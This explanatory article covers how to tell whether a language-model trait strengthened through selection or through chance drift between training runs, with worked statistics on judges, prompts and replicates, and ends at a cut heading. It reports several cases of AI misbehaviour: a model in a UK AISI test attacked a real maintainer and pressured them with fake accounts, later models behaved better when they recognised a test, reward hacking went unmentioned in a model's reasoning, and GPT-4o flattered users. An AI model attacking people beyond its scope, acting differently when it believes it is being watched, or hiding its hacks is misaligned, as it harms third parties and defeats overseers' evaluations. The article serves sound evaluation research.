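# How to tell whether a trait has consolidated or merely drifted between AI training runs

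## Why a stronger trait in a newer model has several possible causes

A trait of a language model is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as agreeing with whatever the user says or refusing requests. Developers and outside researchers measure a trait by giving the model a set of prompts and calculating the share of answers that show it, called the trait score. For example, a model might agree with a user's mistaken claim in 12% of its answers, and the company's next model in 18%.

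A gap of six points may well mean that the company's training rewards giving way. But it can also appear when nothing in training favoured the trait and the newer model happened to come out more pliable, when the testers asked too few questions, or when the program that grades the answers changed between the two tests. In that last case, the models may not differ at all.

### How a model is made, and where chance comes in

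A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of examples used at billions or trillions. In fine-tuning, the model then learns from chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same sequence for ChatGPT.

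A training run is one complete execution of such a recipe, and it produces one model. A number called the seed determines the random choices in the run. Running the recipe again with a different seed produces a replicate, and replicates are never exactly alike.

In pretraining, the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) varied these one at a time on identical data, and either change alone gave the models distinguishable patterns of output. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies the same two sources of chance in fine-tuning, the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters. Reinforcement learning adds another, because the model samples its answers at random and only an answer it produces can earn a reward. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same accuracy reward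 but different seeds gave measured effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have shown an effect in either direction.

### Four explanations for one gap

The gap between two trait scores is a sum:

> observed difference = effect of selection + drift + sampling error + instrument change

Selection is any step in training or release that systematically favours outputs or models because they show the trait or something correlated with it. Drift is change from one model to the next that comes from chance in training rather than selection.

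Sampling error arises because testers try only some prompts and collect only some answers. With 200 independent answers from each model, the standard error of the gap between 12% and 18% is about 3.6 points, so a six-point gap is weak evidence that the models differ. With 2,000 from each, it falls to about 1.1 points, and sampling error alone becomes a poor explanation for the gap.

Sampling more answers from a model measures its score more precisely, but it does not reduce drift between training runs, so the model may still have scored high by luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one recipe was trained repeatedly with only the seed changed, the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling. The usual error bar covers only sampling, so it would have left out most of the noise.

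Instrument change covers anything in the test that moves the score while the trait stays the same, such as new prompts, a new grader, different settings, or a model that has become better at recognising tests. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an extreme case. A protocol with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the evaluator gave an average coupling score of 1.176 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June the same protocol, calling the same named version of GPT-4o, gave zero in all eight. The paper attributes the collapse to a silent update of the evaluator, which is an inference by elimination, though it is hard to think of a better explanation. A researcher who had used this protocol to compare a May model with a June model would have found an enormous change even if the trait had stayed the same.

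Chance affects both models, so the drift term is the newer model's deviation minus the older one's, and sampling error works the same way. The terms can also have opposite signs. A six-point rise could come entirely from selection. It could also be three points of drift, two of sampling error, two of instrument change and minus one of selection, at a company that had been training against the trait. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, raises the same problem with a misalignment rate that goes from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how much of the increase comes from the AI judge and how much from the model's own variability.

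A different comparison isolates each term:

- To find the instrument change, researchers test the old model again alongside the new one, with the same prompts, grader and settings. A difference between the old model's two scores, beyond sampling error, cannot come from training.
- To estimate sampling error, they look at how much the score varies across prompts and repeated answers from one model.
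- To learn how large drift can be, they train replicates of one recipe and measure the between-run spread, which is the standard deviation of the trait score across them.
- To isolate selection, they repeat the training with the suspected reward or data removed or reversed, and compare the averages of several replicates on each side.

The effects of selection and drift don't simply add together, because selection itself depends partly on chance. A reward for flattery can only strengthen flattery that the model produces, and whether the model produces any early in training is partly luck. The same reward may therefore strengthen flattery a lot in one replicate and barely at all in another. The sensible convention is to count the average across replicates as the effect of selection, and each run's distance from that average as drift.

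The selection term is also the loosest of the four. A bigger model or a new pretraining corpus might raise a trait on average without anyone favouring it, and a comparison of two recipes would count that rise under selection, along with any rise from reward. Separating the two requires control training runs that change only the suspected cause.

### What counts as selection

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, gives a more exact account of selection. It treats an AI model's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make the model more likely to agree when a user sounds upset. A pattern's influence is how much the probabilities of the model's actions would change if the pattern were removed. Patterns gain influence when training rewards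 the behaviour they cause. One can predict which patterns will gain influence by tracing how the behaviour each one causes affects whether it survives in the released model.

A reward can therefore select for a trait that it doesn't explicitly target. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a reward for user approval selects for agreement, even if the developer didn't intend it. But a high trait score doesn't prove that the trait was selected, because much of what a language model does is left over from pretraining. Conversely, some behaviours that would earn reward never appear because the model never tried them.

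Deliberate redesign also counts as selection. A developer that writes training examples to make the next model refuse more requests is favouring outputs that show the trait. This case differs from other kinds of selection only in that someone could ask the developer about it.

Selection acts in three places. The most familiar is on outputs during training, where reward makes some answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that these ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. It also judged that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and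 OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so selection is a plausible but undemonstrated cause.

Selection also acts on the data that one model passes to the next. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers and mix the successful attempts into the training data of later models. Companies choose these attempts because they succeeded, but any style or attitude in them carries over too. Forethought calls this "direct inertia". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a reward favoured goblin and gremlin metaphors that then turned up in a later model's fine-tuning examples.

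The last possible cause is the choice among candidate models. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until a model meets their specifications, discarding versions along the way. The GPT-4o update also went through this kind of selection. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI launched it. There can be many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

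A trait can be stronger in a newer model because the developer chose that model from several candidates whose traits varied by chance. If 27 candidates differed only by chance, the highest scorer would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. A developer that picks the candidate users like best may therefore pick an unusually flattering one, even though no reward in training favoured flattery. Retraining once with the same recipe would then produce an ordinary model, and a researcher might conclude that the trait had merely drifted. A fair replication has to repeat the selection as well as the training.

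A trait has consolidated if selection caused it to rise, the rise lasts, and the rise recurs in replicates. A single pair of scores, such as 12% and 18%, establishes none of these conditions.

### Two kinds of drift

The word drift comes from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, biologists developed models of it while looking for chance-based alternatives to natural selection, and they still disagree about what exactly it is. Millstein, a philosopher of biology, argues for defining drift and selection as processes rather than by their outcomes, since the two can produce indistinguishable outcomes and can operate in one population at the same time. Her argument applies well to AI models, because a six-point change in a trait looks the same whether drift or selection produced it.

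How drift behaves over several releases depends on what each model takes from the one before. A lineage is a series of models in which each is built from the weights, the outputs or the recipe of earlier ones. Where weights or outputs pass down, chance changes add up. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out for very simple text generators that learn from one another's unfiltered output. If a form makes up a share μ of the text, and the next generation learns from M fresh samples, the expected share stays at μ while its variance grows by μ(1 − μ)/M. (Population geneticists know this as the Wright–Fisher process.)

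If each model learns from 1,000 answers by its predecessor, and 12% of the answers show the trait at first, chance will typically shift that share by about one percentage point in one generation and a little over three after ten. Real training sets are far larger, so this source of chance variation is tiny, and Riis does not claim that modern language models follow his equations. But random effects of the seed can accumulate in the same way when each new model starts from the previous one's weights.

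If the developer instead trains each model from scratch and passes down only the recipe, chance differences don't accumulate, and scores scatter around a fixed average. Researchers who study fossil lineages fit standard models to both patterns, as in *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*. They model accumulating chance differences as an unbiased random walk, whose steps average zero, and scatter as stasis, which is uncorrelated variation around a constant. In a random walk, the typical distance from the starting point is three times as large after nine steps as after one, whereas under stasis the tenth model is typically no further from the first than the second was.

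A trait can also weaken as it is inherited, which neither pattern captures. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model a fondness for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy generate more, and continued for ten generations. The fondness passed from model to model through the numbers alone. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, its immediate successors in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The rate of decay will not carry over to commercial models, because the channel was deliberately narrow and the team had picked two of its three starting models because more of their output passed the filter. Still, the trait weakened as it was passed down, so inheritance alone is a poor explanation for a stronger trait in a newer model.

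Much of the industry uses "drift" more broadly. Kaplan calls any change in a model's tendencies "disposition drift", including changes he caused on purpose by training on harmful advice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) uses "behavioural drift" for unintended changes that can break a customer's application, and lists new weights, new safety policies, changes to the serving system and ordinary randomness among the possible causes. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or abstaining. That share can be large while a trait score stays the same, if as many requests switch one way as the other. These are reasonable things to monitor, but they don't separate the possible causes of a stronger trait. From here on, "drift" means only the part of a change that comes from chance in training.

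### Why the cause matters

If selection raised the score from 12% to 18%, and the developer keeps the same reward, data or release test, the next model will probably score higher still, unless the trait can't get much stronger or something else in training counteracts the selection. The increase also has a cause that the developer can look for and remove.

Drift supports neither expectation. If each model inherits the previous one's weights, the best guess for the next score is 18% again, with a fall as likely as a further rise. If the developer trains each model from scratch and 18% was high by chance, the next score will probably be lower even if the developer changes nothing. A developer that mistakes a chance high for selection may remove a useful reward signal and then credit the removal when the score falls. Attributing a selected trait to chance is probably the worse mistake, because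 the developer will then train the next model under the same selection pressure.

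## Checking that the measurement has not changed

Before asking why a newer model scores higher on a trait, researchers have to make sure that both scores came from the same test. It makes sense to check this early because the check requires no training and a changed test can produce a gap of any size.

### Freezing the test and re-scoring old answers

The researchers begin by fixing everything that goes into a score:

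- the prompts, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message
- the tools that the model may use, such as a web search or a command line
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words and how much it may write
- the judge, which is the person or (far more often) the language model that decides whether an answer shows the trait

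Test settings can change a model's score substantially. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents, which are language models that a program called a scaffold connects to tools and runs in a loop. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. Another, Devstral-2, solved 63.8% with one scaffold and 35.4% with another. These scores measure ability, but settings probably affect scores for flattery or refusal too.

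The researchers then test both models in the same week, ideally alternating between them. A system can change while keeping the same version name, as happened with the GPT-4o evaluator whose scores fell to zero within a month. Companies also change the software that serves their models, and web search results change from month to month. If both models are tested under the same conditions, such changes at least affect both.

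Finally, the researchers take the answers that the old model gave in the original test and score them again with the new judge. Suppose this gives the following figures:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's saved answers | 20% | 26% |
| New model's answers | ? | 29% |

The original scores rise nine points, from 20% for the old model to 29% for the new one. Six of those points come from the judge, because the old model's saved answers are the same text in both columns but score 20% in one and 26% in the other. The remaining three points could easily be sampling error, since with 1,000 independent answers from each model their standard error is about two points.

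Filling in the empty cell, the old judge's score for the new model, is also worthwhile. If that score is 23%, the gap between the models is three points under either judge. If it is 20%, there is no rise under the old judge, and somebody has to read the new model's answers to find out what in them the two judges score differently.

Even if the judges agree, both could be making the same mistake. Suppose the new judge catches 90% of the answers that show the trait and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The old model's score of 26% then corresponds to a true rate of 20%, and the new model's score of 29% to a true rate of 23.75%. But if the new model writes more warmly, and this leads the judge to wrongly flag 13.75% of its answers that don't show the trait, its true rate is also 20%. People can check for this by labeling answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Reliably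 detecting a difference as small as 3.75 points in how often the judge wrongly flags answers takes nearly 1,200 answers without the trait from each model.

Testers can also have the old model answer the same questions again and score the fresh answers with the new judge. If the fresh answers score 28% and the saved ones score 26% under that judge, something else may have changed, such as the tools or the serving software. This check requires access to the old model, which its developer may retire, so testers should save full answers, including any reasoning and tool results, as well as the scores.

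### How much a score moves when nothing changes

A model's score varies between runs even when nothing in the setup changes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests decide whether the agent succeeded. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 120 benchmark runs and 60,000 task attempts.

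Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes all randomness, did not help, because the software that runs a model performs its arithmetic slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing. These tiny differences can change a word, and each later step of the agent builds on that word. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up with different solutions.

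Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Several configurations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, so the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A gap of three points or more would appear by chance about one time in six. With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages falls to about 0.7, and a three-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

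Repeating a test shows how much the score varies on the same prompts. A different set of prompts would add more uncertainty, and a retest can't show how much scores vary between training runs. For a score of 31.4% on 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but DeepSWE-preview's test runs at that level varied by only 1.0. They varied less because every run used the same tasks, and a model reliably solves some and reliably fails others.

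### Whether each prompt still measures the same trait

An identical test can still suit one model better than another. Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with a simple scaffold called nano-agent, but by only half a point with another scaffold, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview's developers had used R2E-Gym in its training, which may explain some of the difference. A researcher who froze either scaffold would get a repeatable comparison, but the measured gap between the models would depend on which scaffold they chose.

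Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, calls the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to:

> P(answer | trait level, group) = P(answer | trait level)

An arithmetic test made of long word problems lacks this property if some pupils read English poorly. Their poor reading will make them score lower than others who are equally good at arithmetic.

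For language models, each model takes the place of a group. A common way to write the relation between a trait and a single prompt is:

> log-odds that model m shows the trait on prompt i = aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)

Here θₘ is the strength of the trait in the model. The number bᵢ is the strength at which the prompt brings out the trait in half of the answers, and aᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates strong from weak. Measurement invariance requires aᵢ and bᵢ to be the same for both models. If they are, and the prompts are about equally sharp, a stronger trait should raise the log-odds by a similar amount on every prompt. (Log-odds are better than percentages here, because a prompt that already scores 98% has almost no room to rise.)

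Researchers can check this item by item by calculating the change on each prompt and looking for outliers. Suppose a test of agreement with users' mistaken claims has 100 prompts, with 20 answers to each, and the score rises from 26% to 29%. That is 60 extra agreeing answers out of 2,000, or less than one per prompt if the rise is even. But the whole rise could come from five prompts that each went from 0 agreeing answers to 12, while the other 95 did not change. The researchers should then read those five prompts. They might find claims that were false when the testers wrote them and have since come true, in which case the newer model is simply better informed.

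Some prompts will appear to change by chance. For a prompt near the average, with 20 answers from each model, the standard error of the change is about 14 points. About five in a hundred such prompts would therefore move by more than 27 points even if nothing had really changed. A jump of 60 points is much larger than chance would usually produce.

Removing suspicious prompts can hide a real change, because a trait can grow in just one narrow area. For example, a newer model might flatter only people who show it their poems. It makes sense to report the score with and without the suspicious prompts, and to give a reason for each removal that doesn't depend on which way the score moved.

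The item check also can't detect a change in the test that affects all the prompts equally, because it only compares the prompts with one another. The formula contains only the difference between θₘ and bᵢ, so a change in the model's trait looks exactly like an equal and opposite change in every bᵢ.

### Rewording the prompts

Small changes to a prompt, even to its punctuation, can change a language model's scores on tests of ability. Researchers know much less about how wording affects alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One small experiment in 2026 tried 26 rewordings on 14 models, in tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery. No kind of rewording moved the scores in a consistent direction across all three tests. In the flattery test, however, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did. Presenting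 the question as hypothetical also consistently increased flattery, though weaker models accounted for much of that effect. The experiment showed that wording can matter, but it started from only seven prompts, too few to estimate reliably how much.

A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, is a clearer example. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people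 or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the attack, using a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

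The team ran the same comparison on seven models and found that the result depended on the question. When the team asked whether an attack would harm real people, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said it would. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found clear evidence of a gap between what the models said and what they did in three of them. Anyone who switched from the first question to the second between two releases could have concluded that a model had become more consistent.

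A single frozen wording is not enough, because its effect cancels out of the comparison only if it changes both models' scores equally. A better test puts perhaps ten rewordings of each prompt to both models and calculates the gap in scores for each set. If the newer model scores higher under all ten, wording is a poor explanation for the gap. If the gap ranges from minus five points to plus eleven, its average of three doesn't mean much. New wordings also help when the testers published the original prompts, because the newer model may have seen the originals in training.

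### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is in an alignment test. If the newer model recognises the test more often, its score for bad behaviour can fall even if it would behave no better outside the test. This is an instrument change, even though the testers have altered nothing. It can also hide a rise in bad behaviour outside the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their investigation to 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named a target that the model was allowed to attack. The team measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target. They also recorded the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

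| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

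The Opus and Mythos models are all Anthropic's Claude models. Those that came after Mythos 5 did far better than it did, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues' reading of the transcripts from the incident replays suggested that such suspicions generally led a model not to attack. They therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

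Suppose that Opus 5 is as disposed to attack as Mythos 5, at 60%, but never attacks when it recognises a test. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of samples to bring its overall rate down to 1%. If it recognised the test in only half of them, spread evenly across the scenarios, its rate would be 30%. So unless it recognised the test almost every time, some of the fall probably reflects a real change in its disposition to attack.

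Transcripts alone don't show how often a model recognizes a test. When the team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, though it had raised the idea by itself in only 2% of samples. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but others may reflect recognition that the model never wrote down. For the same reason, comparing only the transcripts in which neither model mentions a test doesn't help much. Those transcripts may also come from scenarios in which the model never came close to attacking.

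A model may also recognise a test more often from some prompts than from others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. An average awareness rate can therefore look harmless even when recognition is concentrated in the prompts that measure the trait.

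Awareness can also raise a score, because a model may do things in a setting it takes to be fake that it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's output stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Opus 5.5's 0% may understate what it would do there. Both errors would make the measured gap between the two models too large.

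The table contains another failure of measurement invariance, unrelated to awareness. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more skilled model with the same disposition would have scored higher. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater skill may partly explain the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room for text before finishing, so it might have scored higher in a longer test. A fair comparison of dispositions would have to include earlier steps that both models can take.

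These results leave open whether the later Claude models are less inclined to attack, better at recognising tests, or (most likely) both. Researchers can at least report each model's awareness rate beside its trait score and make the scenarios more realistic. More directly, they can change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### When the sign of a trait fades and the trait does not

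Testers usually infer a disposition from some sign of it, and training can remove the sign while leaving the disposition in place. Reward hacking, for example, means earning a high score in training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly. Testers can conveniently detect it by searching a model's written reasoning for talk of shortcuts, but training could remove that talk without stopping the hacking.

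Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

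Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, going by the 26% increase in telltale features, 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A researcher would report a fall of 61% by counting hacking terms, a fall of about 10% by counting mentioned hacks, and a rise of 26% by examining the solutions.

The run was not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size in production models. Google also had a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the model's thoughts, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the pressure on the reasoning a convincing explanation for the fall in the first run.

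The remedy is to measure a trait by at least two signs, including one that training could not easily remove without changing the trait itself. A tester studying flattery might count compliments and also record whether the model corrects a user's factual errors. If the newer model stops giving compliments but still leaves errors uncorrected, its tone has changed but it is as flattering as before. AISI's awareness figures need the same care because they come largely from written reasoning, and a later model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them just as well.

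## Measuring how much identical training runs differ

A gap that survives the checks on the measurement may still be drift. Whether a rise from 12% to 18% is large depends on how far the score would have moved if the developer had trained the older model again without changing anything. Replicates show how far. If ten replicates of the old recipe score between 10% and 14%, chance is a poor explanation for the newer model's 18%. If they score between 6% and 19%, the old recipe could easily have produced a model that scores 18%.

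Researchers have to score the replicates on the trait itself, because equally skilled models can have different dispositions. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. On a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, the correlation that measures bias ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7 across the 25.

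A later experiment trained simple game-playing agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and both groups included fully capable agents. In another set of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, exactly one preferred a white gem to a yellow line without losing any skill. Five or ten replicates are good for estimating ordinary variation, but they would almost certainly not have included an outcome this rare.

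### Where the differences come from

Researchers measure how much each source of randomness contributes by varying it and holding the others fixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports such an experiment on image classifiers, with 4,000 training runs per condition. When the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to the images all varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points. When only the starting weights varied, it was 0.158.

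*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models with 300 million weights, using five runs per condition. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If these contributions were separate, varying both should have given about 0.0105, but it gave 0.0082. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same overlap in image generators, where the variances from starting weights, data order and the noise added during training add up to 129% of the variance with all three varied.

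The likely reason is that training is unstable. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) shows that small changes to the starting weights grow into large differences in the final ones. One small change is enough to make a run end with different weights, so a second change adds little further variation.

Even the hardware can introduce that change, through the same kind of tiny arithmetic differences that make repeated tests of one model vary. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on graphics processors had different weights within 100 steps, even with everything else fixed, and later made noticeably different predictions. *Nondeterminism and Instability* reports that these tiny differences can matter as much as changing every starting weight.

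Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't always change the result much. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a 300-step reinforcement-learning run for a question-answering system. Repeating it with the same seed moved the score by 0.0010, while three different data seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.0054. A single repeat of a short run is weak evidence about long ones, but it does show that same-seed reruns can make training look more repeatable than it is.

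The safest approach is to vary every seed at once, in every stage of training. Fixing the data order usually lowers the measured spread only slightly, but the effect is larger in short training runs. When the image classifiers trained for only four passes through the data, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied.

### Estimating the spread

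The calculation is simple. Researchers train k replicates, give them all the same frozen test, and compute the variance of the scores:

> s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)

Here xᵢ is the score of one replicate and x̄ is their average. This variance still includes sampling error, so researchers subtract it:

> between-run variance = s² − sampling variance

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) uses this correction to isolate the effect of the seed on the loss of five small language models. If five replicates' scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each score has a sampling error of 1.5 points, the between-run spread is √(6.25 − 2.25), or 2.0 points. The sampling error used here is how much a score varies when the same model answers the same prompts again. It is smaller than the sampling error given by the usual formula for a percentage.

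A handful of replicates gives a very rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve and the estimated spread is 2 points, the true spread could plausibly lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Replicates | 95% interval for the true spread |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |
| 25 | 1.6 to 2.8 points |

Many of the studies below used three seeds. That is enough to show that the seed matters, but not enough to say how much.

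### What retraining does to a trait score

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data with no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the seed, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion parameters scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

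Some of those nine points are sampling error, because the models picked their words partly at random in that test. But this randomness gives each score a standard error of at most two points, and five such scores would typically span less than five points. The training seed probably accounts for a good part of the rest, although this was the widest gap among many comparisons. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so a researcher with a single run would have found the increase but could easily have misestimated its size.

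*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and building several new datasets intended to raise its accuracy. Three runs of the same configuration with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured.

The extra runs overturned five conclusions the team had already written down. An effect of 6.9 points survived because it was based on 15 separately trained models. The team calculated that the effects based on single runs would have needed 11 to 40 replicates of each recipe. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, so the size of the seed's effect is also very uncertain.

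Other traits of the same three models varied by different amounts. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. But they left out the requested final line in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. A spread between runs therefore applies only to the trait it was measured on, so a developer that knows how much accuracy varies between replicates still doesn't know how much flattery varies.

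The spread also depends on the training recipe. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter and plainer Korean, then gave it 8,139 questions about social groups. The accompanying text never gave enough information to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown". Across three seeds, the share of answers that picked the stereotyped option rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points. Once Han allowed for questions that share their wording, only the rise of 1.24 was distinguishable from zero. Testing one model twice changed the share by 0.013 points, so an error bar based on retests would have made all three rises look distinguishable from zero.

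Han also trained three replicates on each of three other versions of the training answers, and compared how often the models gave any answer other than "unknown". For three of the four versions, the range across replicates was between 0.21 and 0.88 points. For the remaining version, which kept the answers short but preserved their hedges and clarifying questions, the changes were −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points, a range of 4.23. Three seeds are too few to estimate any of these ranges precisely, but the size of the gap suggests that replicates of this version do vary more.

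The training method seems to be one reason recipes differ. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. It measured how often each model sided with the Democrats after several kinds of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Some then went through reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, or both. The table gives the standard deviation of this rate across three seeds, in percentage points.

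| Post-training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Each figure combines results from 11 datasets with different mixes of opinion, which makes it steadier than an ordinary estimate from three models, though the same three seeds are used throughout. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled or tripled the spread in two of the models, perhaps because sampling answers adds randomness, but it did not do so in Llama. Ordinary training settings also matter. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports that the effect of the seed on the loss was up to three times larger with a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment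 to the weights bigger, or with smaller batches of data.

If the newer model went through more reinforcement learning than the older one, replicates of the old recipe may therefore understate how much the new model could have changed by chance. Ideally, the developer replicates both recipes.

A result can also be statistically significant within one run and still fail to recur. *Why2Speak* found a significant effect in every run when compared with that run's own controls, including the accuracy-reward run whose effect had the opposite sign to the other two. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared, so the controls within each run couldn't establish the effect of the reward.

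### Pretraining, outliers and unreliable tests

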